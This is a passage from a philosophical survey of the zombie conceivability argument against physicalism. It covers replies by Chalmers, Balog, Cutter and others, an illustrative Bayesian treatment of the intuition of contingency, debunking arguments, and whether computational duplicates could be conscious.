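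Chalmers and Jackson replied in 2001 that P can include the statement that nothing else exists, which rules out the second liquid. They also denied that the derivation needs an explicit definition of "water", because someone who understands the word could work out from a complete description of the world which stuff in it was water. They added that a preference for simple explanations may be part of a priori reasoning.

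The physicalist may also benefit if ideal reasoning includes a preference for simplicity. Someone who knew P and also knew when each experience occurred might then conclude that the experiences were brain states, since this would be simpler than adding laws to connect them. Chalmers can answer that she could work out from P what is in the lakes, but not when experiences occur. The dispute is then over whether "there is a clear liquid in the lakes" follows from P more directly than "Jones is in pain" does. It seems to, as long as we describe what the liquid does and not how it looks to anyone.

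### Necessities that reasoning could not reach

If Block and Stalnaker are right, even an ideal reasoner can't rule out that P is true and there is no water, although no possible world is like that. Chalmers calls this sort of necessity a strong necessity. It would differ from the necessity of "water is H2O" because its denial would not be true in any possible world, even when evaluated by its primary intension. Someone who conceived of the denial would therefore not be misdescribing a real possibility. A physicalist who accepts that zombies are ideally conceivable, and who isn't a Russellian monist, has to say that physical facts necessitate experience in this strong way.

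Chalmers sees no clear example of a strong necessity. Balog rejects his principle but explains its appeal. If every necessary truth follows from our concepts and ordinary facts about the actual world, we can learn what is possible by reasoning and observation. Strong necessities would be a further kind of fact, and it would be unclear how anyone could know them.

*The Inconceivability Argument* (Cutter 2023) presents two examples from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer that have nothing to do with the mind. Many philosophers think that Confucius could not have existed without the set whose only member is Confucius. Yet we can conceive of a world with Confucius and no sets. Many also think that particles arranged in the shape of a chair must make up something, yet we can conceive of them making up nothing. "Set" and "make up" don't seem to depend on the hidden nature of our surroundings, so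 the explanation that worked for water doesn't apply here.

A philosopher who denies that there are sets still faces the problem. If there are no sets, then presumably there could not have been any, but we can conceive of a world that contains them. One could reply that the existence of sets is contingent, or that the rules for "set" and "make up" settle these questions by definition, but Cutter finds both replies contentious. Chalmers has a reply to Schaffer, since he has defended a view on which some questions about what exists have no objective answer. But this reply makes the argument against physicalism depend on a controversial view about chairs and sets.

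These examples answer one complaint against physicalists, that they invent strong necessities only to save their theory. They don't show that the connection between brain and pain is a strong necessity. An identity theorist may also deny that she needs a special law of metaphysics. If pain is C-fibre firing, the necessity follows from the identity by Barcan Marcus's derivation, just as it does for Clemens and Twain. It is still peculiar, on her view, that reasoning does not reveal the identity, since neither concept picks out its object by a feature the object could have lacked.

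David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Stalnaker each proposed a subtler way for a physicalist to accommodate zombies. On their proposal, our concept of consciousness refers to a special non-physical property if our world contains one, and otherwise to a suitable physical property. We can't tell by reasoning alone which kind of world we are in, so we can't rule out that zombies are possible. But if our world is purely physical, they are impossible. Chalmers replies that this shows only that it is conceivable that zombies are possible, whereas the first step of his argument says that zombies are themselves conceivable, in the sense that reasoning alone can't rule out that our own world contains them.

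### Whether the principle defeats itself

In *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, Mizrahi and Morrow take the positive version of Chalmers's principle, which says that conceivability entails possibility, and apply it to itself. They claim that we can conceive of the principle being false. If the principle is true, then it is possible for it to be false, so conceivability isn't conclusive evidence of possibility, which contradicts the principle.

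To show that the principle is conceivably false, Mizrahi and Morrow imagine intelligent beings with a selective defect, like the gaps in perception that some stroke patients have. Even after ideal reflection, these beings take some impossible things to be possible, such as a particular object having been made of something else. Chalmers can answer that someone with such a defect isn't an ideal reasoner. Mizrahi and Morrow think this makes the principle trivial, since the beings would then count as conceiving of a situation only if it was possible. But Chalmers defines ideal conceivability by what perfect reasoning can rule out, and it is a substantive claim that everything such reasoning leaves open is possible. Mizrahi and Morrow's example also concerns what an object could have been made of, which is usually a matter of secondary possibility.

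Their other argument is harder to answer. They imagine a perfect, all-powerful deity who controls every event and whose nature could not have been different. Whatever happens in its world happens necessarily, so from there no other world is possible, and the principle is necessarily false. In S5, a standard system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is true, which we can write as

◊□p → p

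where ◊ means "possibly". It follows that if the deity is so much as possible, the principle is false. And if the deity is impossible, Mizrahi and Morrow argue, then something conceivable is impossible, so the principle is false anyway.

Chalmers has to say that the deity is conceivable only until we think harder. An ideal reasoner might rule it out by arguing that some things could have been otherwise, but that if the deity were possible, S5 would imply that nothing could have been otherwise. This argument works only if she can know without evidence that some things could have been otherwise. It would be circular for her to establish this by conceiving of them otherwise and then applying the principle.

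Balog tries to use zombies to refute the principle. If a zombie world is possible, it contains a zombie Jackson who gives the same lectures as the real one. Balog argues that what zombie Jackson calls "pain" is the brain state that makes him say the word. He can't rule out by reasoning alone that P is true and nobody has what he calls pain, so by the principle this ought to be possible. But it is impossible, because what he calls pain is a brain state that P already includes. If he used the argument for dualism, he would then be reasoning from true premises about his own concepts to a false conclusion, so the principle must be at fault.

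Chalmers objects that the zombie's word "pain" doesn't refer to anything. Balog replies, much as Carruthers and Veillet do, that zombies have the states they talk about. When a zombie says he took an aspirin because of a headache, his explanation seems correct, and on most theories of reference his word would refer to the brain state.

Balog has since limited this conclusion. Her Yogis recognise some of their brain states directly, without any feeling, and might call one of these states "flurg". They can't rule out P without flurg, but Balog thinks they wouldn't be tempted to infer that flurg is non-physical, because they have no grasp of what it is. She concludes that the zombie argument persuades people because they do grasp what pain is like, and not merely because they find no contradiction. If positive conceivability requires such a grasp, zombies lack it, and her refutation applies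 only to the negative version of the principle. She uses a different argument against the positive version, based on creatures that are both purely physical and conscious.

### Arguments that run the other way

Mizrahi and Morrow's deity illustrates a general danger. Physicalism and dualism both imply claims about what is necessary, so a principle that lets us infer possibility from conceivability may prove either view if that view is conceivable. Bayne raised this problem for Kripke's argument in 1988. *Consciousness, Conceivability, and Intrinsic Reduction* (VandenHombergh 2018) discusses an argument of this kind. Applied to pain, it runs as follows.

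1. It is conceivable that pain is C-fibre firing.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If two things are distinct, they are necessarily distinct.
4. So pain is C-fibre firing.

Step 3 is the counterpart of the theorem that identical things are necessarily identical. A dualist could accept the theorem and reject step 3, but VandenHombergh thinks the same reason supports both. If pain and C-fibre firing are one thing in some possible world, it would be absurd for that thing to be distinct from itself in the actual world.

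On Byrne's reading, Kripke relies on an intuition and doesn't need step 2. But it also seems to many people that pain could turn out to be C-fibre firing. Kripke would presumably say that this reflects only what we can't rule out. An identity theorist says the same about the intuition that pain and C-fibre firing could each occur without the other.

The same reversal works against Chalmers, even when physicalism is only the claim that the physical facts necessitate experience. Frankish (2007) imagines "anti-zombies", Richard Brown (2010) calls similar beings "shombies", and Balog calls hers "illuminati". All are conscious physical duplicates of us in a purely physical world. If such a world is possible, its physical facts are enough for experience. A zombie world would have the same physical facts and nothing else, so it could not lack experience. So at most one of these worlds is possible.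 If ideal conceivability entails possibility, at most one is ideally conceivable, even if both are easy to imagine.

The dualist can answer that zombies and shombies are not equally conceivable. Someone who tries to imagine a shombie may only imagine a body and a pain occurring together, and the two would also occur together if a law of nature linked them. To imagine a shombie, she has to add that nothing in that world exists besides the physical. But someone who imagines a zombie also has to add that it matches Jones in every physical detail and that it has no experience. In Kung's terms, both people assign the decisive part of what they imagine rather than picturing it.

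According to VandenHombergh, Chalmers and some others accept that physicalism is inconceivable in the ideal sense, even if it is conceivable at first sight. VandenHombergh reports an objection by Campbell and colleagues that this needs an argument, and that anyone who had one would no longer need zombies. One candidate is Chalmers's point about structure and dynamics, that our physical concepts have no a priori link to our concepts of experience. But this would explain equally well why we find no contradiction in shombies, so it gives dualism no advantage if conceivability is negative. The negative version of the principle therefore seems untenable unless one of the two descriptions turns out to contain a contradiction. The positive version survives only if one side can show that the other doesn't imagine what it claims to.

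VandenHombergh also thinks the stalemate harms dualists more. Physicalists need not rely on shombies, because they have other arguments, such as those from mental causation and simplicity. He thinks the dualist's main arguments all depend on the intuition that experience could differ from its physical basis.

He advises physicalists to defend an identity theory, not just the claim that the physical necessitates the mental. If it is possible that pain is identical to C-fibre firing, step 3 alone lets us conclude that it is. We need a further assumption, such as S5, to infer that physical facts necessitate pain from the possibility that they do. This difference matters little against opponents who accept S5, as most philosophers do for metaphysical possibility. The result is still surprising, because the identity theory is the stronger claim and might have seemed easier to refute.

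### A reply from the essence of experience

Proponents of shombies say they can accept everything Chalmers assumes and still reach a stalemate. Brown, who returned to the argument in 2025, doesn't want physicalists to give up on a physical explanation of consciousness merely because zombies seem conceivable. In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) defends the dualist side, arguing that shombie proponents can't accept all of Chalmers's assumptions.

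If shombies are ideally conceivable and conceivability entails possibility, then zombies are not ideally conceivable. Someone who knew P and reasoned perfectly could therefore work out every truth about experience. Cortesi infers that she would regard each experience as just a physical entity or a combination of physical entities. But Chalmers also assumes that the primary and secondary intensions of phenomenal concepts coincide. Cortesi takes this to imply "phenomenal essentialism", the thesis that we can grasp the essence of an experience by thinking of how it feels. He concludes that some physical states would then have an essence that consists entirely in how they feel. He expects most physicalists to reject this, and he repeats David Lewis's complaint that discoveries in neurophysiology can't be so easy.

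Cortesi then argues that phenomenal essentialism is hard to deny. To deny it, he thinks, is to say that someone could be in excruciating pain without necessarily having a real experience of pain. The same argument applies if one replies that only the appearance of pain, not the pain itself, is essentially as it seems, because the appearance then has an essence that we can grasp. If we say that the appearance also differs from how it appears, we start an infinite regress.

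The argument's weak point is the step from coinciding intensions to an essence that consists entirely of feeling. The intensions of "pain" coincide if, in every possible world, something is pain exactly when it feels like pain. That makes the feeling essential to pain, but it doesn't establish revelation, the thesis that introspection shows us pain's whole essence. Cortesi at first says only that the feeling is at least part of an experience's essence, which a physicalist who rejects revelation can accept.

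Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to reductive physicalists who think that ideal reasoning would rule out zombies. Loar, Papineau and Balog don't think it would, and they reject the step from ideal conceivability to possibility. Cortesi leaves open whether their position is compatible with phenomenal essentialism.

### From inconceivability to falsity

Cutter is not a physicalist, but he has never found the zombie argument entirely convincing. He starts from the conclusion that physicalism is inconceivable, which others find embarrassing.

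1. It is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths.
2. If that is inconceivable, then Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any such collection.
3. If Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths, then physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"In virtue of" means that one fact constitutes another, not that it causes it. We can easily conceive of many such cases. A traffic jam behind an accident, for example, exists wholly in virtue of hundreds of cars slowing down and stopping. But we can't conceive of a traffic jam that exists wholly in virtue of a bearded man saying "abra kadabra", although we can imagine his words magically causing one. Nor can we conceive of a lump of matter that is bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter thinks it is just as inconceivable that someone has a vivid experience of pink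 wholly in virtue of how colourless atoms move or what computations her parts perform. He thinks a more powerful mind couldn't conceive of this either, because the difficulty doesn't come from the number of atoms.

Schaffer's examples of sets and chairs don't affect this argument. In them, we can conceive of something impossible, but a counterexample to step 2 would have to be a truth that even an ideal mind could not conceive. We can easily conceive that a chair exists in virtue of how its particles are arranged. The phenomenal concept strategy doesn't obviously help the physicalist either, since it explains why we can conceive of more than is possible. Cutter allows that psychology can presumably explain why we find certain things inconceivable, but he denies that this makes them any more likely to be true. Psychology can presumably also explain why we can't conceive of something red and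 green all over at once.

Cutter also argues that supporters of the zombie argument have to accept his step 1. If they could conceive of Q holding wholly in virtue of some physical truths, their own principle would imply that this is possible. Facts necessitate whatever they fully constitute, so it would be possible that the physical truths necessitate Q. By S5, they would in fact necessitate Q, and zombies would be impossible. Cutter concludes that one can reasonably accept his argument without the zombie argument, but not the other way round.

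Nagel could accept step 1 and reject step 2, because he thinks we lack the concept that would connect brain and experience. Cutter's ideal mind reasons perfectly, but it is only guaranteed to have the concepts in the statement it is considering. Those are the physical and phenomenal concepts that Nagel thinks are inadequate. If he is right, what we can't conceive with those concepts may still be true. Cutter also needs to claim that no concept could make the connection intelligible, or that we could not be missing one.

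An identity theorist can object to step 3. If pain is C-fibre firing, then Jones's being in pain and his C-fibres' firing are the same fact, and a fact doesn't hold in virtue of itself. It is hard to conceive that Mark Twain was tall in virtue of Samuel Clemens's being tall, but that is no reason to think they were two men. Cutter defines physicalism as the view that physical truths fully ground the truths about experience, and he counts two truths as distinct whenever reasoning alone can't connect them. An identity theorist can reject both the definition and the way of counting truths. To answer one who does, Cutter would have to argue that the identity itself is inconceivable, and Balog finds no contradiction in it.

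## How much the intuition weighs once its cause is known

Philosophers have not agreed on any principle that turns the intuition of contingency into a proof of dualism. But fallible evidence can still carry weight, as testimony does even though witnesses make mistakes. How much the intuition weighs depends on what we count as the evidence and on what we learn about how people come to have the intuition.

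### The seeming and what seems to be the case

Suppose it seems to a woman that Jones's C-fibres could have fired without his toothache. The evidence may be the psychological fact that this seems possible to her, which physicalists and dualists can both accept while disagreeing about what explains it. Or the evidence may be that the firing really could have occurred without the toothache. If she has that evidence, pain is not C-fibre firing and the dispute is settled, but a physicalist will deny that she has it.

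We can describe perception in the same two ways. A man at a window may cite as evidence the fact that it is raining, or only the fact that it looks that way to him. The second description is safer but gives weaker evidence about the weather, because it would be true even if a film crew were spraying water past the glass.

### Bealer's defence of intuitions as evidence

Doggett and Stoljar mention that some people may think that how possibilities strike us is no evidence at all. Bealer (1996), in *A priori knowledge and the scope of philosophy*, argues that such views defeat themselves. By an intuition he means an intellectual seeming. As Marcus William Hunt summarises him, this is a conscious episode that differs from a belief, because we can have either without the other, and it is basic evidence although it can be wrong. For example, it still seems true to Bealer that for any condition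 there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, although he knows that this principle leads to a contradiction. A physicalist may similarly be unable to shake off the intuition of contingency, so its persistence alone is little reason to trust it.

Bealer points out that philosophers use intuitions as evidence all the time. Suppose a man looks at a pasture full of poodles that look like sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in it. By chance, one real sheep is standing out of sight among the poodles. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Philosophers therefore reject the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and their evidence is the intuition that there could be such a man and that he would not know there is a sheep.

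An empiricist who counts only experience as evidence has to give up this argument. Bealer thinks that excluding intuitions is as arbitrary as counting sight but not touch or hearing. He adds that empiricists rely on intuitions about what counts as an observation or a justified belief when they formulate their view. An empiricist could answer that we can check hearing against sight, but we can check an intuition about metaphysical possibility only against other intuitions. That is a reason to give such intuitions less weight, but it doesn't show that they have none.

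According to Bealer's theory, modal reliabilism, intuitions are evidence because, roughly, people who fully understood the concepts involved and thought in good enough conditions would have mostly true intuitions. We may not understand the concepts that well in the case of pain. Nagel thinks our concepts of experience and the brain are inadequate for seeing how the two are connected. If he is right, the intuition about Jones could be false even if Bealer is right about intuitions in general. Bealer's point that "pain" is semantically stable doesn't rule this out, since a term can have a stable reference that we only partly understand.

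### Van Inwagen on remote possibilities

According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), Peter van Inwagen holds that we know many claims about what is possible in everyday life and science, and even some in philosophy. But he denies that we can know, or even reasonably believe, that disembodied souls are possible. This counts against the form of the intuition in which Jones's pain occurs without any body. The same doubt may apply to zombies, which seem at least as remote from ordinary life.

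Van Inwagen compares judgements of possibility with judgements of distance. We can tell by eye roughly how far away a tree is, but not the sun. According to Visser (2019), van Inwagen accepts that reasoning can extend our knowledge of what is possible, as it helped astronomers to find the real distances. But he thinks there are many claims we still can't judge, such as the claim that there could be transparent iron. He says that philosophers who think they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves", and that at least one of them can't tell his ordinary judgements of possibility from those he has picked up from other philosophers.

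*Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes van Inwagen's example of a naturally purple cow. A philosopher will confidently say such a cow is possible without having asked whether there could be a suitable purple pigment, or whether a cow's DNA could contain the instructions for making it and placing it in the coat. Van Inwagen thinks that someone who hasn't asked such questions has not, in any useful sense, tried to imagine a world with purple cows.

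A dualist can reply that zombies are easier in this respect. A zombie's chemistry is the same as ours, so we know that chemistry is possible, and the dualist only has to leave out the experience. But whether the experience can be left out is the question at issue. People learn to judge whether a sofa will fit through a door by pushing sofas through doors, but nobody has had such feedback on whether a brain state could occur without its experience.

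Van Inwagen's scepticism applies equally to a physicalist who just feels that zombies are impossible. It is less of a problem for one who infers this from the identity of pain with a brain state and supports the identity with arguments about mental causation and simplicity. It is also hard to say how remote from ordinary life a case must be before we should stop trusting our judgment of whether it is possible, since pastures full of disguised poodles are remote from ordinary life too.

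### Undercutting and overriding defeat

If the intuition is evidence, a physicalist needs something that defeats it. Doggett and Stoljar use a distinction from epistemology between overriding and undercutting defeaters. Suppose a wall looks red. If a friend says she painted it white, we have an overriding defeater, a reason to believe that the wall isn't red, which we have to weigh against how it looks. If she says instead that a red lamp is shining on it, we have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer much of a reason to think so.

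For experience, an overriding defeater is a general reason to believe the physical facts necessitate the mental facts, such as the argument from mental causation. An undercutting defeater is a fact about how the appearance of contingency arises. Doggett and Stoljar read Nagel's footnote as an attempt to provide an undercutting defeater, and they allow that there may be overriding ones too.

The distinction is relevant to Kripke's demand that identity theorists explain the intuition away. A physicalist with a strong enough overriding defeater can reasonably believe the intuition is false without knowing what produces it. She is like someone who trusts the friend about the paint but can't work out why the wall looks red.

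### Whether every cause undercuts

Hill and McLaughlin say that zombies seem possible because we use independent processes to conceive of experiences and of physical states. In his 1999 reply, *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers argues that this explanation does not undercut the intuition. People also use different processes for colour and for shape, which explains why they can conceive of red squares, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Our mathematical beliefs presumably have psychological explanations too, so if every such explanation undercut the belief it explained, we would have to give up mathematics.

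Chalmers thinks an explanation has to show why zombies seem possible and why we should expect that appearance to be wrong. He thinks Kripke does both for heat, by identifying a real possibility that we misdescribe, but that Hill and McLaughlin do only the first. Hill and McLaughlin add that a sensation and its brain state would seem contingently connected even if they were one state. Chalmers suspects this is like saying that 1 + 1 would seem to be 2 even if it were 3.

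The reply is that some causes do undercut an intuition. Doggett and Stoljar's examples are a misfiring in the brain and a device that Cartesians have implanted there. Such causes would make zombies seem possible whether or not they were. We can test whether the red lamp makes things look red regardless of their color by shining it on a white wall. A similar test is harder for zombies because, on the usual view, whatever is possible could not have been impossible. If zombies are in fact possible, asking how things would have seemed if they had been impossible is like asking how sums would have seemed if 1 + 1 had been 3.

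We can still ask how reliable the same process is in cases where we know the answer. This is why Hill's examples of water, heat and the thinking words matter, and why Doggett and Stoljar answer with the perfect actor. Arithmetic is reliable because a child who adds wrongly usually gets a different answer when she counts again. Imagining colours and shapes together is reliable too, since we have seen plenty of red squares.

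When two concepts are unconnected, finding no contradiction in a supposition is poor evidence that it is possible. We find no contradiction in supposing that Samuel Clemens is not Mark Twain, though they are the same man, just as we find none in supposing that Clemens is not Ulysses S. Grant. So if a person thinks zombies are possible merely because her concepts of pain and the brain are unconnected, learning this should undercut her intuition. A dualist may answer that she relies on her grasp of what pain is, and not merely on the absence of a contradiction. The physicalist then has to show that this grasp would mislead her too.

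### A worked example

We can put the effect of an undercutting defeater into numbers, which are only illustrative. Suppose that physicalism and dualism are the only options, and that someone gives each a probability of 0.5 before she considers the intuition. Let the evidence be the psychological fact that people have it, and suppose that this fact has a probability of 0.95 if dualism is true. By Bayes's theorem, with even prior odds, the probability of dualism given the intuition is

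0.95 ÷ (0.95 + p)

where p is the probability that people would have the intuition if physicalism were true.

| What she thinks of the physicalist's explanation | p | Probability of dualism, given the intuition |
|---|---|---|
| There is no good explanation | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| It is as likely as not to work | 0.6 | about 0.61 |
| It works | 0.9 | about 0.51 |

0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. If the explanation works, the intuition is about as likely under physicalism as under dualism, so having it barely helps us decide which is true. But even a good explanation doesn't make the intuition evidence for physicalism, because that would require p to be higher than 0.95.

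An overriding defeater changes the prior odds instead. Suppose the argument from mental causation has persuaded someone to give dualism a probability of 0.1, and she knows of no good explanation of the intuition, so that p is 0.3. The intuition then raises the probability of dualism to about 0.26, so she remains a physicalist even though the defeater hasn't weakened the intuition as evidence.

The figure of 0.95 is open to question too, because some dualists accept that physical causes are enough to produce everything we say and do. On their view, the same brain processes would make people say that zombies are possible whether dualism or physicalism was true, so what people say is equally likely on both views and is evidence for neither. Dualists who think that experiences affect the brain can avoid this result, since they can say that people have the intuition because they have noticed that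 experience is distinct from the brain.

### When the evidence is the possibility itself

This calculation leaves out what matters most to someone who thinks her evidence is that zombies are possible. If physicalism is true, zombies are impossible, so this evidence would raise the probability of dualism to 1. Explaining why people have the intuition can give her a reason to doubt that she has this evidence, but it doesn't change how strongly the evidence would support dualism.

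The dualist can't simply assume she knows that zombies are possible. Anyone who gives physicalism a probability of 0.5 must give the possibility of zombies at most 0.5, because the two are incompatible. To go higher, she has to explain how she knows. If she says only that zombies seem possible to her, she is relying again on the psychological fact that she has the intuition. She may instead say she sees that they are possible, and physicalists can't refute that just by pointing out that a mistaken person would say the same. A man who sees rain through his window may know it is raining even though a film crew could have fooled him. But if he learns that there is a film crew in the street, he should stop being sure, even if the rain is real. What he learns is an undercutting defeater, and one can affect the dualist in the same way.

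She also has opponents who say the reverse seems possible to them, such as Richard Brown, who returned to his shombie argument in 2025. If zombies and shombies seem equally possible to someone, and she has no reason to trust one intuition over the other, the two intuitions cancel out. Cortesi's 2026 argument against shombies would give her such a reason, but only if she accepts his doubtful claim about the essence of pain.

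### The meta-problem and debunking arguments

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) proposes a research programme that is the most general attempt to explain intuitions about experience. The meta-problem is to explain why we think and say that experience is hard to explain. Chalmers counts the intuitions about zombies and inversion among those that need explaining. Since saying things is behaviour, he expects that we can in principle explain what people say about experience through neural or computational mechanisms, without mentioning experience.

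1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

This is a debunking argument, which uses the origin of a belief to show that the belief is unjustified or unreliable. People have made similar arguments against belief in God and in objective moral truths. Step 2 rests on the idea that if the cause of a belief is unconnected to what the belief is about, the belief could be true only by luck.

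Chalmers offers three replies. Jones's belief that he is in pain may contain the pain, in which case no explanation of the belief is independent of pain. Jones's direct acquaintance with his pain may justify the belief, whatever caused the belief. And "independent" may mean different things in the two steps. We can explain people's belief in tables in physical terms, without using the word "table", but this doesn't discredit the belief if the physical processes we describe make up tables or if tables help cause the belief. An explanation that doesn't mention experience may likewise describe processes that experience helps cause. An identity theorist can similarly say that if the ache is a brain state, an explanation that mentions the brain state also mentions the ache.

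These replies protect Jones's belief that his tooth hurts, but they do much less to protect the intuition of contingency. Being acquainted with an ache doesn't obviously acquaint him with the possibility of the same brain state occurring without it. Even if the ache helps cause his intuition, it would do so whether or not that possibility was real. Chalmers notes that some physicalists have tried to debunk belief in dualism without debunking belief in experience. They need only an argument against the intuition, which doesn't require them to deny that anything hurts.

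Chalmers also considers an argument from coincidence, which he finds harder to answer completely. If the mechanisms behind our intuitions about experience could have operated without experience, it seems lucky that the intuitions are correct. A dualist can say that laws of nature connect the mechanisms with experience, but then it seems lucky that those laws hold. One reply, which Chalmers takes from Hedda Hassel Mørch, is that experiences are by nature causal powers, and that nothing else could play their role in producing these intuitions. This would remove the coincidence, but it would also mean that any being with the same mechanisms must have experiences. Zombies would then be impossible, and the intuition that they are possible would be false.

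Philosophers disagree about how much a solution to the meta-problem would settle. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that it probably won't help us explain experience. Klein and Barron think physicalists should welcome work on the meta-problem. They see its core as the fact that experience seems arbitrary, and think the experimental interventions that would explain experience would also explain why it seems so. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees that explaining the intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness. But he complains that Chalmers, when criticising physicalists, goes back to emphasising the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts, which Papineau thinks was never a plausible explanation of the intuitions.

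Illusionists such as Frankish go further and say that experience, as philosophers conceive of it, doesn't exist. Chalmers replies that it obviously does. Kammerer (2021) argues in *How can you be so sure?* that this reply begs the question. A physicalist who wants only to undercut the intuition of contingency can stay out of that dispute. Chalmers accepts that physicalism is safe if experience merely seems non-physical, but says we still wouldn't know why there is something it is like to be us.

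### Stoljar's ignorance hypothesis

Doggett and Stoljar reject Nagel's footnote and refer the reader to Stoljar's book *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) for a different approach. In it, Stoljar suggests that we are ignorant of some kind of physical fact relevant to experience, where "physical" covers any fact that isn't itself about experience. He imagines intelligent slugs living on a mosaic of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie. The slugs can detect triangles and circles but not the slices that make up the circles. A slug might think it could imagine a mosaic with all the same basic tiles but no circles. It would be wrong, because it would have kept only the triangles the same.

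If we are like the slugs, someone who seems to imagine a zombie has imagined a being that matches Jones in the physical respects we know about. Such a being may be possible, but it isn't a complete physical duplicate, so its possibility doesn't count against physicalism. Adding that the zombie matches Jones in every physical respect, known or unknown, doesn't help the argument against physicalism, because a slug could likewise say "all the basic tiles, whatever they are" and find no contradiction in leaving out the circles.

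The hypothesis avoids the objections that Doggett and Stoljar raise against Nagel. It covers zombies however we imagine them, and it doesn't discredit the perfect actor case, since we know well enough what behaviour is. Someone who finds the hypothesis likely should set p high in the calculation, because we would expect ignorant people in a physical world to have the intuition.

But we have no example of the missing facts. Chalmers would say that any further physical facts would, like those we already know, concern structure and dynamics and leave out experience. Stoljar therefore needs facts of another kind, and if they concern the inner nature of matter, his view comes close to Russellian monism. Shea objects that ignorance of the right theory doesn't explain why this intuition is harder to give up than others. The hypothesis is also of little use to someone who identifies pain with a brain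 state we already understand, because if the relevant facts are unknown, C-fibres as we now describe them might well have fired without pain.

### Polcyn on a standing conviction of dualism

*The Conceivability Argument and the Intuition of Dualism* (Polcyn, 2010) builds on Papineau's intuition of distinctness. Zombies seem possible even to physicalists, and Polcyn infers that this is because physicalists have a standing conviction, at some intuitive level, that dualism is true. If people could have that conviction in a purely physical world, zombies could seem possible to them there too. Our judgements about whether mind and body could exist separately would then be unreliable.

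Polcyn's argument is strongest as a warning against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman feels that pain and brain activity are two things, concludes that either could occur without the other, and then cites that possibility as evidence that they are two things. Her only evidence is still the feeling she began with. Whether people get the intuition this way is an empirical question. Most participants in Díaz's first two studies agreed that pain is just neural activity. If some of them also think that the activity could have occurred without pain, belief in dualism is probably not the reason.

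Polcyn also claims to refute Chalmers's principle that ideal conceivability entails possibility. He argues that because "pain" is semantically stable, people who accept the identity should not be able to conceive of zombies, and that their conviction of dualism must explain why they can. Chalmers can reply that physicalists accept the identity on empirical evidence, which ideal conceivability leaves aside. Someone with no dualist feelings can therefore still find zombies conceivable in this sense. So Polcyn's argument may weaken the intuition as evidence, but it doesn't refute the principle.

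### Explanations that presuppose physicalism

Polcyn accuses Loar and Papineau of begging the question. They describe how pain could be a brain state that we think about in two ways, and on that basis they reject the principle that conceivability entails possibility. But if the principle is true and we can conceive of pain without the brain state, pain can't be that brain state, so Loar and Papineau aren't entitled to assume that it could be. Shea grants that this kind of explanation presupposes physicalism. It is meant to show that if physicalism is true, we should expect people to have the intuition, and the support for physicalism has to come from elsewhere.

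It is legitimate to presuppose physicalism for this purpose. To weigh the intuition, even a dualist needs to know how likely people would be to have it if physicalism were true, and she can find out only by supposing that it is. A detective who asks how likely the muddy footprints would be if the gardener were innocent isn't assuming that he is. Polcyn's charge has more force when a dualist claims to know by reasoning alone that conceivability entails possibility. She can say that the physicalist is supposing something impossible, and the physicalist then needs a separate reason to doubt the principle, such as Schaffer's examples of sets and chairs. Polcyn needs one too, because he assumes that the conviction that dualism is true is compatible with physicalism. If the principle is true and zombies are ideally conceivable, there is no possible world in which physicalism is true and people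 have that conviction.

The physicalist must also explain how the identity could be true. Chalmers argues that Loar's comparison with the walker and the cactus doesn't do this. The walker's concept and the botanist's refer to the same plant because the plant causes the experience by which the walker recognises it. Loar denies that any such experience comes between Jones and his ache, and Chalmers objects that this removes what explained how two such different concepts could refer to one thing. The comparison therefore gives us no reason to expect that "this ache" and "C-fibre firing" refer to one thing.

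A physicalist can accept this, because her reasons for identifying experience with its physical basis are mental causation and simplicity. But even a successful explanation of the intuition only returns the probability of dualism to about what it was before anyone considered the intuition, as in the last row of the table. So a dualist who isn't persuaded by the arguments about causation and simplicity can accept the explanation and remain a dualist.

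## Whether experience could differ between functional or computational duplicates

A zombie would match Jones in every physical detail. A functional duplicate might match him only in how its parts affect one another, with silicon chips in place of neurons, and a computational duplicate might only run the same computation. Many people who are sure that an exact physical copy of Jones would feel his toothache are less sure about these machines. Physicalists also disagree about them, because someone who says that pain is C-fibre firing has to say that a machine without C-fibres feels no pain.

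### What computation might do for experience

Someone who says that the right computation is enough for pain may mean that being in pain is carrying out that computation, that the computation metaphysically necessitates pain, or only that it suffices for pain under the actual laws of nature. Each of these claims implies the next, but not vice versa.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of. A brain could be described as having just two parts, its hemispheres, so Chalmers requires enough detail to determine how the system would behave. He thinks describing every neuron would probably be enough.

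It is less clear what makes two systems computational duplicates. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes and the algorithm it uses to compute it. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, put a list in the same order by different steps. If computational duplicates must share an algorithm, a machine that merely gives the same answers as Jones isn't one. But algorithms usually don't specify how long each step takes. Shiller has asked what a subject would feel if the computer running her mind paused for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience.

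A physical or functional duplicate of Jones presumably carries out every computation he does. The table shows what follows if such a duplicate feels no pain.

| A duplicate without pain | Pain is a computation | The computation necessitates pain | The computation suffices under the actual laws | Pain is a brain state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical duplicate is metaphysically possible | false | false | may be true | false |
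| A silicon functional duplicate is metaphysically possible | false | false | may be true | may be true |
| A computational duplicate on an ordinary computer is metaphysically possible | false | false | may be true | may be true |
| Either of these two machines is possible under the actual laws | false | false | false | may be true |
| Any of these duplicates is merely conceivable | may be true | may be true | may be true | may be true |

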